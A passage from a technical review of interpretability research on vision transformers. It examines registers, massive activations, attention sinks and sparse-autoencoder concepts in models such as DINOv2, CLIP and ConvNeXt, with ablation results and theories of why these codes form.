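$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V;\mathbf{k}',\mathbf{v}') = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^\top\ \ \mathbf{k}']}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\begin{bmatrix}V\\ \mathbf{v}'^\top\end{bmatrix}$$

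Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ contain the queries, keys and values of the real tokens, and $d$ is the dimension of a key. Jiang and colleagues took $\mathbf{k}'$ and $\mathbf{v}'$ from a test-time register, averaged over 1,000 images. Every token can attend to this extra entry, but the entry is the same for all images and cannot store anything. Adding this entry restored the full 71.3 per cent and left no long tokens in any layer.

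The following table collects the ImageNet accuracies.

| Model | What changes | Unmodified | Set to zero | Fixed at a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L | Two massive activations in one layer | 75.5 | 59.8 | 75.5 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | Register neurons; the constant is an attention bias | 71.3 | 55.6 | 71.3 |
| DINOv2 ViT-S with registers | All registers, every layer | 81.9 | – | 81.7 |
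| DINOv2 ViT-B with registers | All registers, every layer | 84.8 | – | 85.0 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L with registers | All registers, every layer | 86.3 | – | 86.2 |
| DINOv2 ViT-G with registers | All registers, every layer | 87.0 | – | 87.0 |
| Masked autoencoder ViT-H | The extra token, every layer | 86.7 | – | 86.7 |

Unlike an ordinary bias, which adds the same amount everywhere, the constant is scaled by how much attention each token's query gives the fixed entry. If that share is $p$, the head's output is $p\,\mathbf{v}'$ plus $(1-p)$ times a weighted average of the other values. The vector $\mathbf{v}'$ carries no information about the image, but $p$ can depend on the image, so the fixed entry also controls how much the other values contribute.

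Massive activations are also not universal among vision transformers. Sun and colleagues found none in DINOv2 ViT-S or in the base and large masked autoencoders. In the large masked autoencoder, one dimension (927) was instead uniformly large across all tokens. In CLIP and DINOv2 ViT-L, fewer than four activations per image stood out. These appeared at fixed dimensions but on different patches.

### Necessary but uninformative

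These experiments distinguish two easily confused properties. A code is necessary if deleting it makes the network worse, and it is informative, as far as the network's performance goes, if replacing it with a constant does. In the first two models in the table, the code is necessary but, at least for ImageNet classification, uninformative.

Many parts of a machine are necessary without representing anything. A table needs its legs, but the legs carry no information about what is on it. Researchers usually test a unit in a vision network by setting it to zero, and it is easy to mistake a large drop in accuracy for proof that the unit represents something important. In the VGG-16 experiments on ski resorts, the units' labels gave a separate reason to think that they responded to snow and mountains. A register neuron has no such label, so the drop alone shows only that the network needs the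 neuron.

*Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026) makes this criticism of zeroing directly. It compares four interventions on small and base versions of DINOv2 with registers and of DINOv3, its successor, and applies them after every block:

- set the registers to zero;
- set them to their average over 5,000 images;
- replace them with random noise of the same mean and variance;
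- exchange them between the images in a batch, independently at each layer.

Zeroing made the attention patterns drift further from normal with each layer, while substituting the average preserved them. The paper takes this as evidence that zeroing causes damage by giving the network inputs unlike any it normally receives. Exchanging registers between images is a particularly good test because each exchanged register is a real one from the wrong picture, whereas an average vector might be unusual.

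Varma and colleagues removed dictionary entries of their sparse autoencoder from the registers of a DINOv2 model. Removing the top five entries reduced the cosine similarity by 48.17 per cent, and removing the bottom five reduced it by 47.05 per cent. Replacing one whole register with its mean reduced it by only about 0.01. They argue that the registers stabilise the network, and that any strong enough disturbance causes the same general failure, whichever entries it removes.

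That reading matches Sun and colleagues' main point, that the network does not need image-specific content from registers. However, the two large drops are nearly equal, which also suggests a more mundane explanation. Researchers who remove dictionary entries often replace the original vector with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction. If that happened here, the reconstruction error could cause most of the damage in both cases. Running the reconstruction without removing any entries would test this.

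### Extreme values and adversarial robustness

A code that is constant may still serve a purpose. One explanation, which concerns training, is that the network has to direct its attention somewhere even when no token is relevant. Fahradyan and colleagues propose another, which concerns robustness to adversarial attacks, tiny changes to an input designed to cause a wrong answer.

Their argument starts from a hidden unit that outputs its weighted sum $\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x} + b$ if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. The unit switches on or off where the sum is zero, and the distance from a vector $\mathbf{x}$ to this boundary is

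$$\frac{|\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x} + b|}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert}.$$

Suppose one entry of $\mathbf{x}$ is 100 and has a weight of 0.5, while the other entries together contribute between −5 and 5. With no bias, the sum lies between 45 and 55, so a small change to the input will not switch the unit off. Without the extreme entry, the sum would lie between −5 and 5, and a small change could easily switch the unit on or off. Extreme values thus keep units away from their switching points and make the network behave more simply around each input.

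Fahradyan and colleagues zeroed the four largest activations in ViT Tiny, a small transformer trained on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell from 71.9 to 59.4 per cent, and the share of predictions that an attack did not change fell from 39.8 to 21.9 per cent. When they zeroed four random activations instead, the figures were 71.7 and 38.8 per cent.

The result is suggestive but does not carry over directly to background tokens. The researchers trained their own small vision networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 or Imagenette (a small subset of ImageNet), and did not test CLIP or DINOv2. In the transformers, they tracked extreme values on the CLS token, not on patches. Their theory leaves out attention and normalisation, and assumes that every unit gives the extreme entry a substantial weight. That assumption would fail in a layer that scales the entry down to almost nothing before it reaches the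 units, as happens in some language models.

The suppression test also only sets the four activations to zero. An attack may then change more predictions just because zeroing has damaged the model. Fixing the activations at their means would be a more informative test. If the theory is right that the network is protected by the size of the entries rather than their variation, it should remain robust.

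One of their side results shows that massive activations can be informative. In the network trained on handwritten digits, the extreme values occupied different positions for different digits but the same positions for examples of one digit, so anyone who knew which entries were large could read off the class. Averaging over all digits would blur these patterns, so mean replacement might well hurt this network, although nobody seems to have tried it. The size of a large value does not reveal whether it is a constant or part of an ordinary class code.

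### Where the bias and memory readings differ

Sun and colleagues offer the bias reading as an alternative to Darcet and colleagues' view that registers store and retrieve global information. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) still uses the memory view but points out a drawback. If a model takes its global information from registers instead of combining the patches, tracing that information back to a place in the image may become harder.

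Many experiments cannot decide between the readings. A probe that finds the class in a register is what the memory reading predicts, but the bias reading does not forbid it, since a token may pick up information that no later layer uses. Moving the outliers to a blank token is no better, because the blank token could take over as memory. The readings disagree about interventions that keep the large constant and remove or falsify the rest:

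| Intervention | Bias reading | Memory reading |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole token with its mean at every layer | No loss | Loss on tasks that need the stored information |
| Exchange tokens between images | No loss | Answers shift towards the other image |
| Replace the token with a fixed key and value | No loss | Loss on tasks that need the stored information |

For ImageNet classification, the results in the first and third rows favour the bias reading. The changes in the DINOv2 models look like noise, since the small model lost 0.2 points and the base model gained 0.2.

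The memory reading could still be right for two reasons. First, registers might hold a copy of something the CLS token also holds, so the network could normally read both but manage with one. Exchanging tokens would help test this, because a wrong copy should do more harm than a missing one. Second, the stored information might matter for other tasks. For vision, Sun and colleagues measured only ImageNet accuracy, which is a coarse measure. Jiang and colleagues tested segmentation and depth estimation and found no loss, but their test-time register could still hold information about the image.

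The aircraft dataset would be a good test, because Darcet and colleagues found that outlier tokens there identified the class far better than ordinary ones. If DINOv2 could still classify the aircraft with a fixed key and value in place of its outliers, the class information in those outliers would be present but unused. Segmentation would be another good test, since the network may need context from the whole image to classify a grey patch as road or sea.

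All of these interventions were done on transformers. Nobody seems to have tried them on the null channel in ConvNeXt, where the code covers the whole background and so outlines the object. Fixing that channel at one value everywhere would erase both the outline and any variation between images. If accuracy then fell, the code might still represent no image feature at any single location, because the network could be using the outline that the locations form together.

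## Why the codes form: theory and training experiments

If vision networks *must* represent image features, something in their training has to force them to. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower a loss, which for a classifier has the form

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)\right],$$

where $x$ is an image, $y$ its label, $f_\theta(x)$ the network's output and $\ell$ a penalty for wrong answers. Hidden units do not appear in this formula. Two networks that give the same outputs have the same loss whatever their units respond to, and the rotation test on AlexNet showed how much those units can differ. That units respond to fur and wheels is something researchers found by looking. The loss does not guarantee it.

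### What the task does require

A classifier needs only a little information about the image to reach its output. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives the minimum for a given accuracy. For 85 per cent accuracy on 1,000 equally common classes, this is about 7.9 bits per image, whereas the pixels of a 224 by 224 colour image take up 1.2 million bits. Every layer has to carry at least 7.9 bits, because each layer receives the image only through the one before. But a layer can carry them anywhere, so most of a vision transformer's tokens could hold no information about the image.

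Some losses require a network to keep more information about the image. A masked autoencoder has to reconstruct missing patches, so its tokens must together keep much of the colour and texture that a classifier could discard. The loss still does not determine what any single unit encodes.

In the last layer, the dimensions that do not affect the loss can be counted. *SING* (2026) examines the null space of image classifiers, meaning the directions in which a feature vector can move without changing any class score. This null space is unrelated to null codes. A ResNet50 computes 1,000 scores from 2,048 features with one linear map, so at least 1,048 dimensions have no effect on the scores. The paper finds that a null space can contain colours, textures and backgrounds. Networks evidently represent some image features that the task does not need, so the presence of a code, whether or not it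 describes the picture, does not show that the task required it.

### Attention that has to go somewhere

The best-known explanation of the codes in transformers starts from softmax, the function that turns a head's scores $s_1,\dots,s_N$ into attention weights:

$$a_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_j}}.$$

A query's attention weights add up to one whatever the scores are. *Attention Sink in Transformers* points out that even when a query matches no key particularly well, its attention must still be distributed among the keys.

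Take 196 tokens that all have a score of 0. Each gets 1/196 of the attention, about 0.5 per cent, and the head outputs the average of all 196 values. That average is a blur of the whole picture, and the head adds it to the residual stream whether or not it is of any use. Now raise one score to 10. Since $e^{10}$ is about 22,026, that token's share becomes 22,026 / (22,026 + 195), or 99.1 per cent. If $\mathbf v_s$ is its value and $\bar{\mathbf v}$ is the average value of the other 195 tokens, the output is

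$$0.991\,\mathbf v_s+0.009\,\bar{\mathbf v}.$$

When $\mathbf v_s$ is close to zero, so is the output, and the head is effectively off. The account therefore holds only if sinks have small values. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, found this in the language models they trained, but Baxevanakis and colleagues saw no consistent pattern across vision models.

The switch also needs a key that works for every input, and a nearly constant token provides one. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how this happens in language models. (A different group wrote *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*.) Normalisation turns all tokens with the same few extreme entries into nearly the same vector. Their keys then hardly vary from text to text and typically occupy only one or two dimensions, so a head can learn queries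 that point towards them. The study included no vision models, but layer normalisation would have the same effect in them.

In a language model, the sink is usually the first token. These models block attention to later text, so the first token can attend only to itself, and the attention step always applies the same linear map to it. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each vocabulary item in first position, more than 98 per cent of them produced massive activations there. In a vision transformer, every token can attend to every other, so no image patch is limited to a fixed map in this way. This may be why the placement of the codes depends on the image. A vision network has to identify expendable tokens by their content, and plain background is a likely place to find them.

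Even the definition of a sink does not fully carry over to vision transformers. One criterion in the survey requires a token to receive many times the mean attention, for example 1,000 times. The attention that each of $N$ tokens gives out sums to 1, so a token receives 1 on average and at most $N$. In a transformer with 197 tokens, no token could therefore reach 1,000 times the mean.

### Explicit biases and gates

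If networks form sinks because they have no harmless place to direct attention, then providing one from the start of training should make the codes unnecessary. An explicit attention bias does this by adding an extra key and value, like those Jiang and colleagues inserted into a finished OpenCLIP model, but learned during training. Sun, Chen, Kolter and Liu tried this in language models, and massive activations did not form, according to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026).

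The closest test in vision gave a less clear result. *DINOv3* (2025), which introduced a seven-billion-parameter model, compared training with no special handling, with four registers, with an attention bias and with gated values. The attention bias left some high-norm patches. In OpenCLIP, which was already trained, Jiang and colleagues' fixed entry had fully replaced the outliers, but only with the register neurons silenced. Perhaps a bias can take over the outliers' function in a finished network without preventing outliers from forming during training.

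The language-model result fits two accounts equally well. In the softmax account, the extra entry gives heads somewhere to put their attention. In the constant-bias account, the codes supply a fixed quantity that the architecture otherwise lacks. Vision transformers are unlikely to lack a plain constant, since their linear layers normally have additive biases, but they do lack a constant that each head can scale up or down depending on the input.

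Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested something close to this with gates, which multiply a head's output by a learned factor. They trained a seven-billion-parameter language model repeatedly, changing one thing at a time. In the table, perplexity measures prediction error (lower is better), the sink ratio is roughly the share of attention heads with a strong sink, and the last column gives the size of the largest activations. All of these results come from language models.

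| Change to the model or its training | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Gate per head that depends on the current token | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Gate per head with a fixed setting | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Second normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Entry-by-entry function instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
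| Loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |

A gate that depends on the input nearly eliminates both the sinks and the extreme values, but a fixed gate does not. This is good evidence that language models use sinks to switch off attention heads when their output is not needed. However, a fixed gate only rescales, so we can infer little from its failure about the effect of adding a constant.

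The other rows are evidence against softmax also explaining the extreme values. With a second normalisation, the sinks remain but the largest activation falls by a factor of seven. When the loss covers only late positions, most sinks disappear and the largest activation grows tenfold. Sinks and massive activations can evidently occur separately, as attention artifacts and high-norm tokens do in DINOv2-L. Softmax may therefore explain why attention concentrates on the background, but not why the vectors there are so large.

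### How the large values grow

In the language models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues examined, one or two early blocks produce the extreme values, the residual stream carries them along, and one or a few late blocks add nearly equal values of opposite sign, which cancel them. In a 64-block LLaMA2 model, this happens at blocks 4 and 62. The early block works as an amplifier. For each affected dimension $k$, its output for a normalised token $\tilde{\mathbf h}$ is approximately

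$$\lambda_k\,(\mathbf s^\top\tilde{\mathbf h})^2,$$

where $\mathbf s$ is a trigger direction that all the affected dimensions share and $\lambda_k$ is a very large gain. Tokens that point along $\mathbf s$ set off all these dimensions at once, in nearly fixed proportions. Other tokens hardly set them off at all.

The register neurons in vision look like a version of this, as a few MLP units write to the same few dimensions. The pattern across layers also looks similar. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* reports that in DINOv2, attention sinks appear soon after the long vectors do, and the largest norm drops again in the last layer. The kind of MLP seems not to matter much. In the language-model experiments, a simpler MLP with the GELU activation function gave a largest activation of 3,369, close to the original 3,818. Replacing the MLPs with single linear layers, or with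 more attention, still gave values above 600, built up gradually over many layers.

Little in a transformer's architecture distinguishes one axis from another, so the concentration of the values in a few dimensions needs a separate explanation. McClendon and colleagues cite work by Elhage, Lasenby and Olah that attributes it to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales the update of each weight separately and so ties training to the individual axes. They also cite Park and colleagues, who trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters using a different optimiser and found none of the usual outliers. If this carries over to vision, the null code is sparse partly because of the optimiser.

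McClendon and colleagues tracked this process during training, again only in language models. Three copies of the same 410-million-parameter model, trained from different random seeds, had no overlap among their three largest sink dimensions. Within a run, the dimensions that ended up largest were already the largest from about step 4,000 of 143,000. Dimensions selected by chance can still represent something, since chance also decides which unit in a vision network becomes the dog detector.

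The size of the values depends heavily on weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. The largest activation grows until the decay offsets the optimiser's updates to the weights that produce it. Across a range of decay settings $\lambda$, the peak was roughly proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, so quadrupling the decay roughly halved it. Without decay, the activation did not peak during the run. This is consistent with the last row of the table, where removing weight decay more than tripled the largest activation while perplexity got slightly worse. The size of an activation therefore doesn't show how much the network depends on it.

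### Pressure from gradients

Chen and colleagues offer a reason for the size that concerns training alone. During training, a network works backwards from the loss to find how each activation should change, and this signal is the gradient. Attention weights route gradients as well as values. If token $t$ gives a share $a_{ts}$ of its attention to token $s$, and $\mathbf g_t$ is the gradient at the head's output for $t$, the gradient for the value of $s$ is

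$$\nabla_{\mathbf v_s}L=\sum_t a_{ts}\,\mathbf g_t.$$

In the example with 196 tokens, suppose every token gives 99 per cent of its attention to the same sink. The sink's value then receives up to 194 times the gradient of a single token if all the gradients point the same way, and about 14 times if their directions are unrelated. In the language models that Chen and colleagues measured, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average for other early tokens.

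A long vector reduces this pressure. Normalisation makes a token's output depend almost entirely on its direction, so if the token is ten times longer, the same small change to one of its entries has a tenth of the effect. Gradients that pass back through the normalisation shrink in the same proportion. On this view, massive activations protect the rest of the network from the gradients that accumulate at sinks.

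Chen and colleagues tested the idea by scaling down the value path. They replaced each value $\mathbf v$ with

$$\hat{\mathbf v}=\frac{\lVert\mathbf v\rVert^2}{\lVert\mathbf v\rVert^2+C}\,\mathbf v,$$

where $C$ is a positive constant that each head learns. This leaves large values almost unchanged but strongly weakens small ones, including those of sinks, along with the gradients that flow through them. In a model with 0.3 billion parameters, the excess gradient at the first token fell from about 40 times the average to 5.6 times. The massive activations shrank and the sinks stayed. In a control version, the researchers applied the scaling only to the gradients, so the change did not directly alter any value on the forward pass. The result was similar, and it is hard to explain if the extreme values exist only for what they do on the forward pass.

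These are all language models that cannot attend to later text, and Chen and colleagues say they do not know whether the mechanism extends to other kinds of transformer. The equation for $\nabla_{\mathbf v_s}L$ holds for any attention pattern, so a background patch that receives attention from the whole image should accumulate gradients too. Gradients run from later layers to earlier ones, so this account is consistent with DINOv2's norms rising a layer or so before its sinks appear. Training a vision transformer with the backward-only version would test this directly, but nobody seems to have done it.

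### Storage or spillover

The accounts so far explain a large constant, but not the class information that probes find alongside it. Darcet and colleagues propose that the network uses redundant patches as spare memory. They also noticed that the norms of their registers, unlike those of the old outliers, seemed to take only certain distinct values, and they left this for future work. Such norms would fit a large constant in each register, though a small remainder could still store information.

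*Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction* (Su, 2026) offers a rival explanation. It proposes that networks trained on whole-image objectives learn a shortcut, in which attention spreads image-level meaning into patches that do not show it. This can help the network recognise the image while making individual patches less useful for tasks such as segmentation. Su calls this "semantic diffusion" and thinks high-norm artifacts are probably a symptom of it.

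To make the shortcut less attractive, Su replaced softmax with entmax-1.5 in every layer of DINOv1 ViT-S/16, a small version of the original DINO. For scores $z_i$,

$$\mathrm{entmax}_{1.5}(\mathbf z)_i=\left[\frac{z_i-\tau}{2}\right]_+^2,$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ turns negative numbers into zero and $\tau$ is the threshold that makes the weights add up to one. Tokens with low scores get exactly no attention, whereas softmax always gives them a little. Su trained four versions for 200 epochs on ImageNet. One of them, "specialisation", processes the CLS token and the patches differently. The first column gives the accuracy of a linear probe on the CLS token, and the other three give the mean overlap between predicted and labelled regions.

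| Version | ImageNet | VOC | ADE20K | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 69.50 | 42.80 | 19.85 | 36.79 |
| Four registers | 70.03 | 44.34 | 19.52 | 36.00 |
| Specialisation | 70.04 | 46.22 | 20.51 | 36.45 |
| Entmax-1.5 | 70.06 | 48.78 | 21.97 | 37.87 |

Entmax was best throughout this table, with a large lead on VOC. Its advantage on depth estimation was tiny, and registers did better on two of the three depth datasets. Su acknowledges that the study covers one small model and does not test stability across seeds, so the differences of about a point may be noise.

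The result is weaker evidence about null codes than it seems. Su reports no token norms, and the original DINO already had clean attention maps, so there may have been no high-norm tokens for entmax to remove. The improvement was in how useful the patches are in general.

It doesn't test the softmax account either, because entmax weights also add up to one. A head with nothing to add still has to attend to something, and entmax lets a sink form at a lower score. If the other 195 tokens have a score of 0, a score of 2 is enough for one token to get all the attention under entmax, but would get it only 3.7 per cent under softmax. Entmax might therefore keep the sinks but reduce the need for extreme values. The norms of Su's models could show whether it does.

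Su's other measurements count against the simplest version of the shortcut explanation. The patch most similar to the CLS token lay inside the box around the object more often in shallow layers than in deep ones, as one would expect if meaning spreads into the background. Yet the shallow layers were much worse for segmentation, and adding the CLS token's features to each patch improved segmentation. Patches seem to need some information from the rest of the image, and how much of it counts as spillover depends on the task.

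### A code without attention

ConvNeXt has a null code but no attention. The softmax account cannot apply to it, because it has no attention weights that must add up to one. It also has no attention to which a bias could be added, and it lacks the step in the gradient account where attention concentrates gradients on one token. The shortcut account could still apply in some form. Each 7 by 7 filter reaches three squares in every direction, so image-level information can cross the 14 by 14 grid in five blocks.

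ConvNeXt shares a residual stream, layer normalisation and MLP blocks with the transformers. Normalisation is the best candidate for a common cause, because changing it in language models removes the extreme values even where sinks persist. The masking proposal of Robinson and colleagues also relies on normalisation. But normalisation explains at most what a large value could do, not why ConvNeXt puts the value on the background.

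Average pooling may create a problem like the one softmax creates. ConvNeXt averages its final 7 by 7 grid before it classifies, so each location has a weight of 1/49, whether it shows the object or the background. The network can't exclude a location from the average, so it can only make that location's contribution harmless, for example by producing a fixed pattern in a channel the classifier doesn't use. This is speculation, but it would be easy to test by training a ConvNeXt whose last step can give locations different weights. If pooling is the cause, the null channel should be weaker in that network.

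The codes may also have more than one cause. *DINOv3* reports two kinds of outliers, some in particular patches and others in particular feature dimensions. ConvNeXt's null channel resembles the second kind. If the two kinds have separate causes, the softmax explanation could be largely correct for high-norm patches but irrelevant to ConvNeXt.

The distinction matters in practice because registers can take over the role of a few patches, but not that of a dimension that is large in most tokens. The released DINOv3 models use registers, so their developers give the high-norm activity separate tokens instead of trying to train it away. The developers found they also had to protect the patch features separately, with a method they call Gram anchoring. As Su describes it, an earlier checkpoint with better patch features serves as a teacher for the later stages of training.

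## Sparse autoencoders: concepts that fire where the object is not

A sparse autoencoder splits each token into parts without a list of concepts, so it could in principle find codes that unit labelling misses. In DINOv2, researchers have found parts that fire on the background, but only when a particular object is in the picture.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The method rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that an activation vector is a sum of a few directions, each of which stands for one feature. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, give it an exact form. A vector $a$ with $d$ entries satisfies the hypothesis if

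$$a = zD = \sum_{i=1}^{c} z_i\,d_i$$

under three conditions. The dictionary $D$ contains far more directions $d_i$ than the vector has dimensions ($c \gg d$). Any two directions are nearly at right angles. And only a few of the coefficients $z_i$ differ from zero. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at exact right angles, but for many thousands that are nearly so. Their slight overlaps do little harm as long as few of them are active at once.

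An autoencoder looks for such a dictionary. In the version that Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, describe, an encoder multiplies the token by a learned matrix and keeps only the $k$ largest results as coefficients. If $A$ holds one token per row and $Z$ the coefficients, training solves

$$\min_{Z,D}\ \lVert A - ZD\rVert_F^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad Z \ge 0,\ \ \lVert Z_i\rVert_0 \le k.$$

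The first term is the squared error summed over all tokens, and $\lVert Z_i\rVert_0$ counts the active entries of token $i$.

The dictionary an autoencoder learns can depend heavily on its random seed. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained the same autoencoder on DINOv2 from different seeds and matched the entries of the resulting dictionaries as closely as possible. The average cosine similarity of the pairs was only 0.54. It rose to 0.93 when they required every entry to be a weighted average of real activations, with small deviations allowed.

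### A dictionary for DINOv2

*Into the Rabbit Hull* uses this more stable kind of autoencoder on the base-size DINOv2 with registers. Each image gives 261 tokens (256 patches, four registers and the CLS token). The dictionary has 32,000 entries, which the paper calls concepts, and eight are active per token. It was trained on 1.4 million ImageNet images and accounts for more than 88 per cent of the variance.

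To find out which concepts matter for a task, Fel and colleagues trained a linear probe for it. If $w_j$ holds the probe's weights for class $j$, the score of a token is $a^\top w_j = \sum_i z_i\,(d_i^\top w_j)$, so the importance of concept $i$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[z_i]\;d_i^\top w_j,$$

its average activation times its alignment with the class.

The average runs over all tokens, which favours concepts that cover a large area. Suppose an "ear" concept activates at 5 on 4 of the 256 patches, and a background concept activates at 0.5 on 180. Their averages are 0.08 and 0.35, so with equal alignment the background concept is more than four times as important. That is reasonable for this probe, which averages the patches. But the importance score measures what the probe uses, and DINOv2 itself learned without class labels.

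Most of the important concepts look like ordinary image features. The top 50 for segmentation all follow object contours, and those for depth respond to perspective lines, shadows or changes in texture. Classification relies on concepts for objects and their parts, but also on some that fire where the object is not.

### The rabbit and its surroundings

For many ImageNet classes, one of the most important concepts fires nearly everywhere in the image except on the object. Fel and colleagues call this an Elsewhere concept. In their examples for rabbits, foxes and cats, it is among the three most important concepts for the class.

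The first of two maps of the rabbit concept shows the concept's activation at each token. It is bright around the rabbit and dark on the rabbit itself. Anyone reading this map in the usual way would conclude that the classifier recognises rabbits by their surroundings.

The second map shows what the concept depends on. The researchers covered random parts of the photograph, ran it through the network and recorded the concept's activation, with 8,000 passes per map. The value at location $i$ is the average activation over all masks $m$ that left this location visible:

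$$\Gamma_i = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x\odot m)\,\big|\,m_i = 1\big],$$

where $x \odot m$ is the masked image and $f$ the concept's activation. This map is brightest on the rabbit. The concept fires on the background, but it needs the rabbit, and Fel and colleagues report that it vanishes when the rabbit is removed. They sum up its meaning as "not the object, but the object exists".

The second half of that phrase has better support than the first. Masking shows fairly directly that the concept depends on the rabbit, although randomly masked photographs are unlike anything the network normally receives. The evidence is a set of examples, without a count of how many of the 1,000 classes have such a concept.

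The "not the object" half could come from the autoencoder. Each token has only about eight active entries. On a patch of lawn, few concepts apply, but on the rabbit's head, concepts for ears, eyes, fur and outline might fill all the entries. A direction that means "there is a rabbit in this picture" could then be present in every token and still be missing from the map wherever the rabbit is. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) lists a similar failure, called feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate in some cases where more specialised entries activate instead. If so, DINOv2 would have spread a whole-image feature over its tokens, much like the "semantic diffusion" that Su describes, rather than learned a negation.

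Researchers could help settle this by measuring how far the rabbit's own tokens point along the concept's direction, or by retraining the autoencoder with more active entries.

Fel and colleagues suggest that class information on the background helps when something hides part of the object. It cannot help when the whole object is hidden, because, they report, the concept disappears along with the object.

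### How this differs from a null code

A null code is nearly the same in every picture, but the rabbit's Elsewhere concept appears only in pictures with a rabbit. A token that carries this concept therefore holds information about the class, but hardly any about its own patch, which could be grass, straw or carpet. So the concept is an image feature in the whole-image sense, as a rabbit detector is, but not in the patch sense.

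Two edits to a photograph of a rabbit on grass should tell the possibilities apart:

| Code | Where it fires | Grass replaces the rabbit | Sand replaces the grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbit ear | On the ear | Disappears | Stays |
| Grass | On the grass | Spreads | Disappears |
| Elsewhere concept for rabbits | Around the rabbit | Disappears | Stays |
| Null code | On uninformative regions | Stays, and may spread | Stays |

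Only the Elsewhere concept's response to losing the rabbit has been tested, and only with masks. The other entries are predictions.

Elsewhere concepts may also explain why Darcet and colleagues' probes could so often predict the ImageNet class from a single ordinary DINOv2 token, even though many such tokens must come from the background.

### Concepts on registers, and concepts of position

To see whether some concepts are specific to particular tokens, Fel and colleagues averaged each concept's activation at each of the 261 token positions. They computed the entropy of this profile, which is low when a concept fires at only a few positions. Only one concept fires exclusively on the CLS token, and it does so in every image, so it probably just marks which token this is.

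Hundreds of concepts fire only on registers. Judging by their top images, they seem to respond to properties of the whole photograph, such as lighting, motion blur, lens distortion or artistic style. Registers make up 1.5 per cent of the tokens, and the same share of the dictionary would be 490 entries, so a count in the hundreds is not very surprising. The variety of these concepts is more informative, because a register that held only a constant would not need hundreds of entries.

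Sun, Chen, Kolter and Liu found that replacing registers with their averages hardly changes ImageNet accuracy. Registers could still hold information such as motion blur, which rarely helps to name an object, without ImageNet accuracy depending on it. A better test would fix the registers at their averages and check whether a probe can still detect blur or lighting in the CLS token and the patches.

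Three other concepts fire fairly weakly across the entire dataset and indicate whether a token is on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image. Using linear probes, Fel and colleagues could read a token's exact position up to layer 8 of 12, after which accuracy collapsed. By the last layers, the position directions lie roughly in a plane, as if the network kept only approximate horizontal and vertical coordinates.

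### Signs that the code is not purely sparse

The three position concepts already break the rule that each direction is active only rarely. Fel and colleagues list further departures from the hypothesis:

- Many entries resemble each other much more than random directions would. For comparison, the researchers computed a set of 32,000 directions spread out as evenly as they could manage, in which no two had a similarity above 0.066.
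- The dictionary uses some dimensions heavily and others hardly at all.
- Some pairs of entries point in almost exactly opposite directions, such as those for white and black shirts.

They conclude that the representation is partly dense. The position concepts are good evidence for this, but the first two observations may depend heavily on the choice of autoencoder. Dictionary entries that must be averages of real activations tend to resemble one another. *Archetypal SAE* compares dictionaries of 2,000 entries for DINOv2 and reports their stable rank, roughly the number of dimensions a dictionary uses substantially. The stable rank was 142 for an ordinary autoencoder and 5.9 for the stable kind. Training an ordinary autoencoder on the same tokens as the 32,000-entry dictionary would show how much of the structure comes from DINOv2.

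### Landmarks instead of directions

Fel and colleagues propose a different geometry, which they call the Minkowski representation hypothesis. In this picture, a concept is a landmark, a particular point in activation space. The landmarks come in groups, for instance one for kinds of animal, one for position and one for depth. A token takes a weighted average within each of a few groups $S$ and adds up the results:

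$$x = \sum_{i\in S}\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,a_{ij}, \qquad \alpha_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_j \alpha_{ij}=1,$$

where $a_{ij}$ is landmark $j$ in group $i$. A direction can be active to any degree, but a token can get no closer to a landmark than the landmark itself.

The idea comes partly from attention. An attention step applies a linear map to each head's weighted average and adds the results, so its output has exactly this form. But the values being averaged differ from image to image, and the proof leaves out the MLP steps, so it does not show that a whole layer has one fixed set of landmarks.

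Three tests on the last layer of DINOv2 are consistent with the hypothesis. A straight line between two tokens soon leaves the region where real tokens lie, while a path through neighbouring tokens stays inside it. Ten landmarks per image reconstruct that image's tokens about as well as the autoencoder does. The landmarks also fall into groups that tend to be active together. Fel and colleagues call this preliminary evidence, and none of it is very specific to the hypothesis. A path built from real tokens will stay near the data in almost any curved set. Fitting landmarks to a single image is also easier than fitting one dictionary to 1.4 million.

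If the hypothesis is right, we cannot determine the parts from one layer's activations alone. For example, a square is the sum of a horizontal and a vertical line segment, but it is also the sum of two squares with sides half as long. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to choose between decompositions.

A null code would fit this geometry well. In ViT-CLIP, a token either has the pattern or does not, which is more like reaching a landmark than moving along a direction, and the landmark would not have to represent anything in the picture.

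### Information scope

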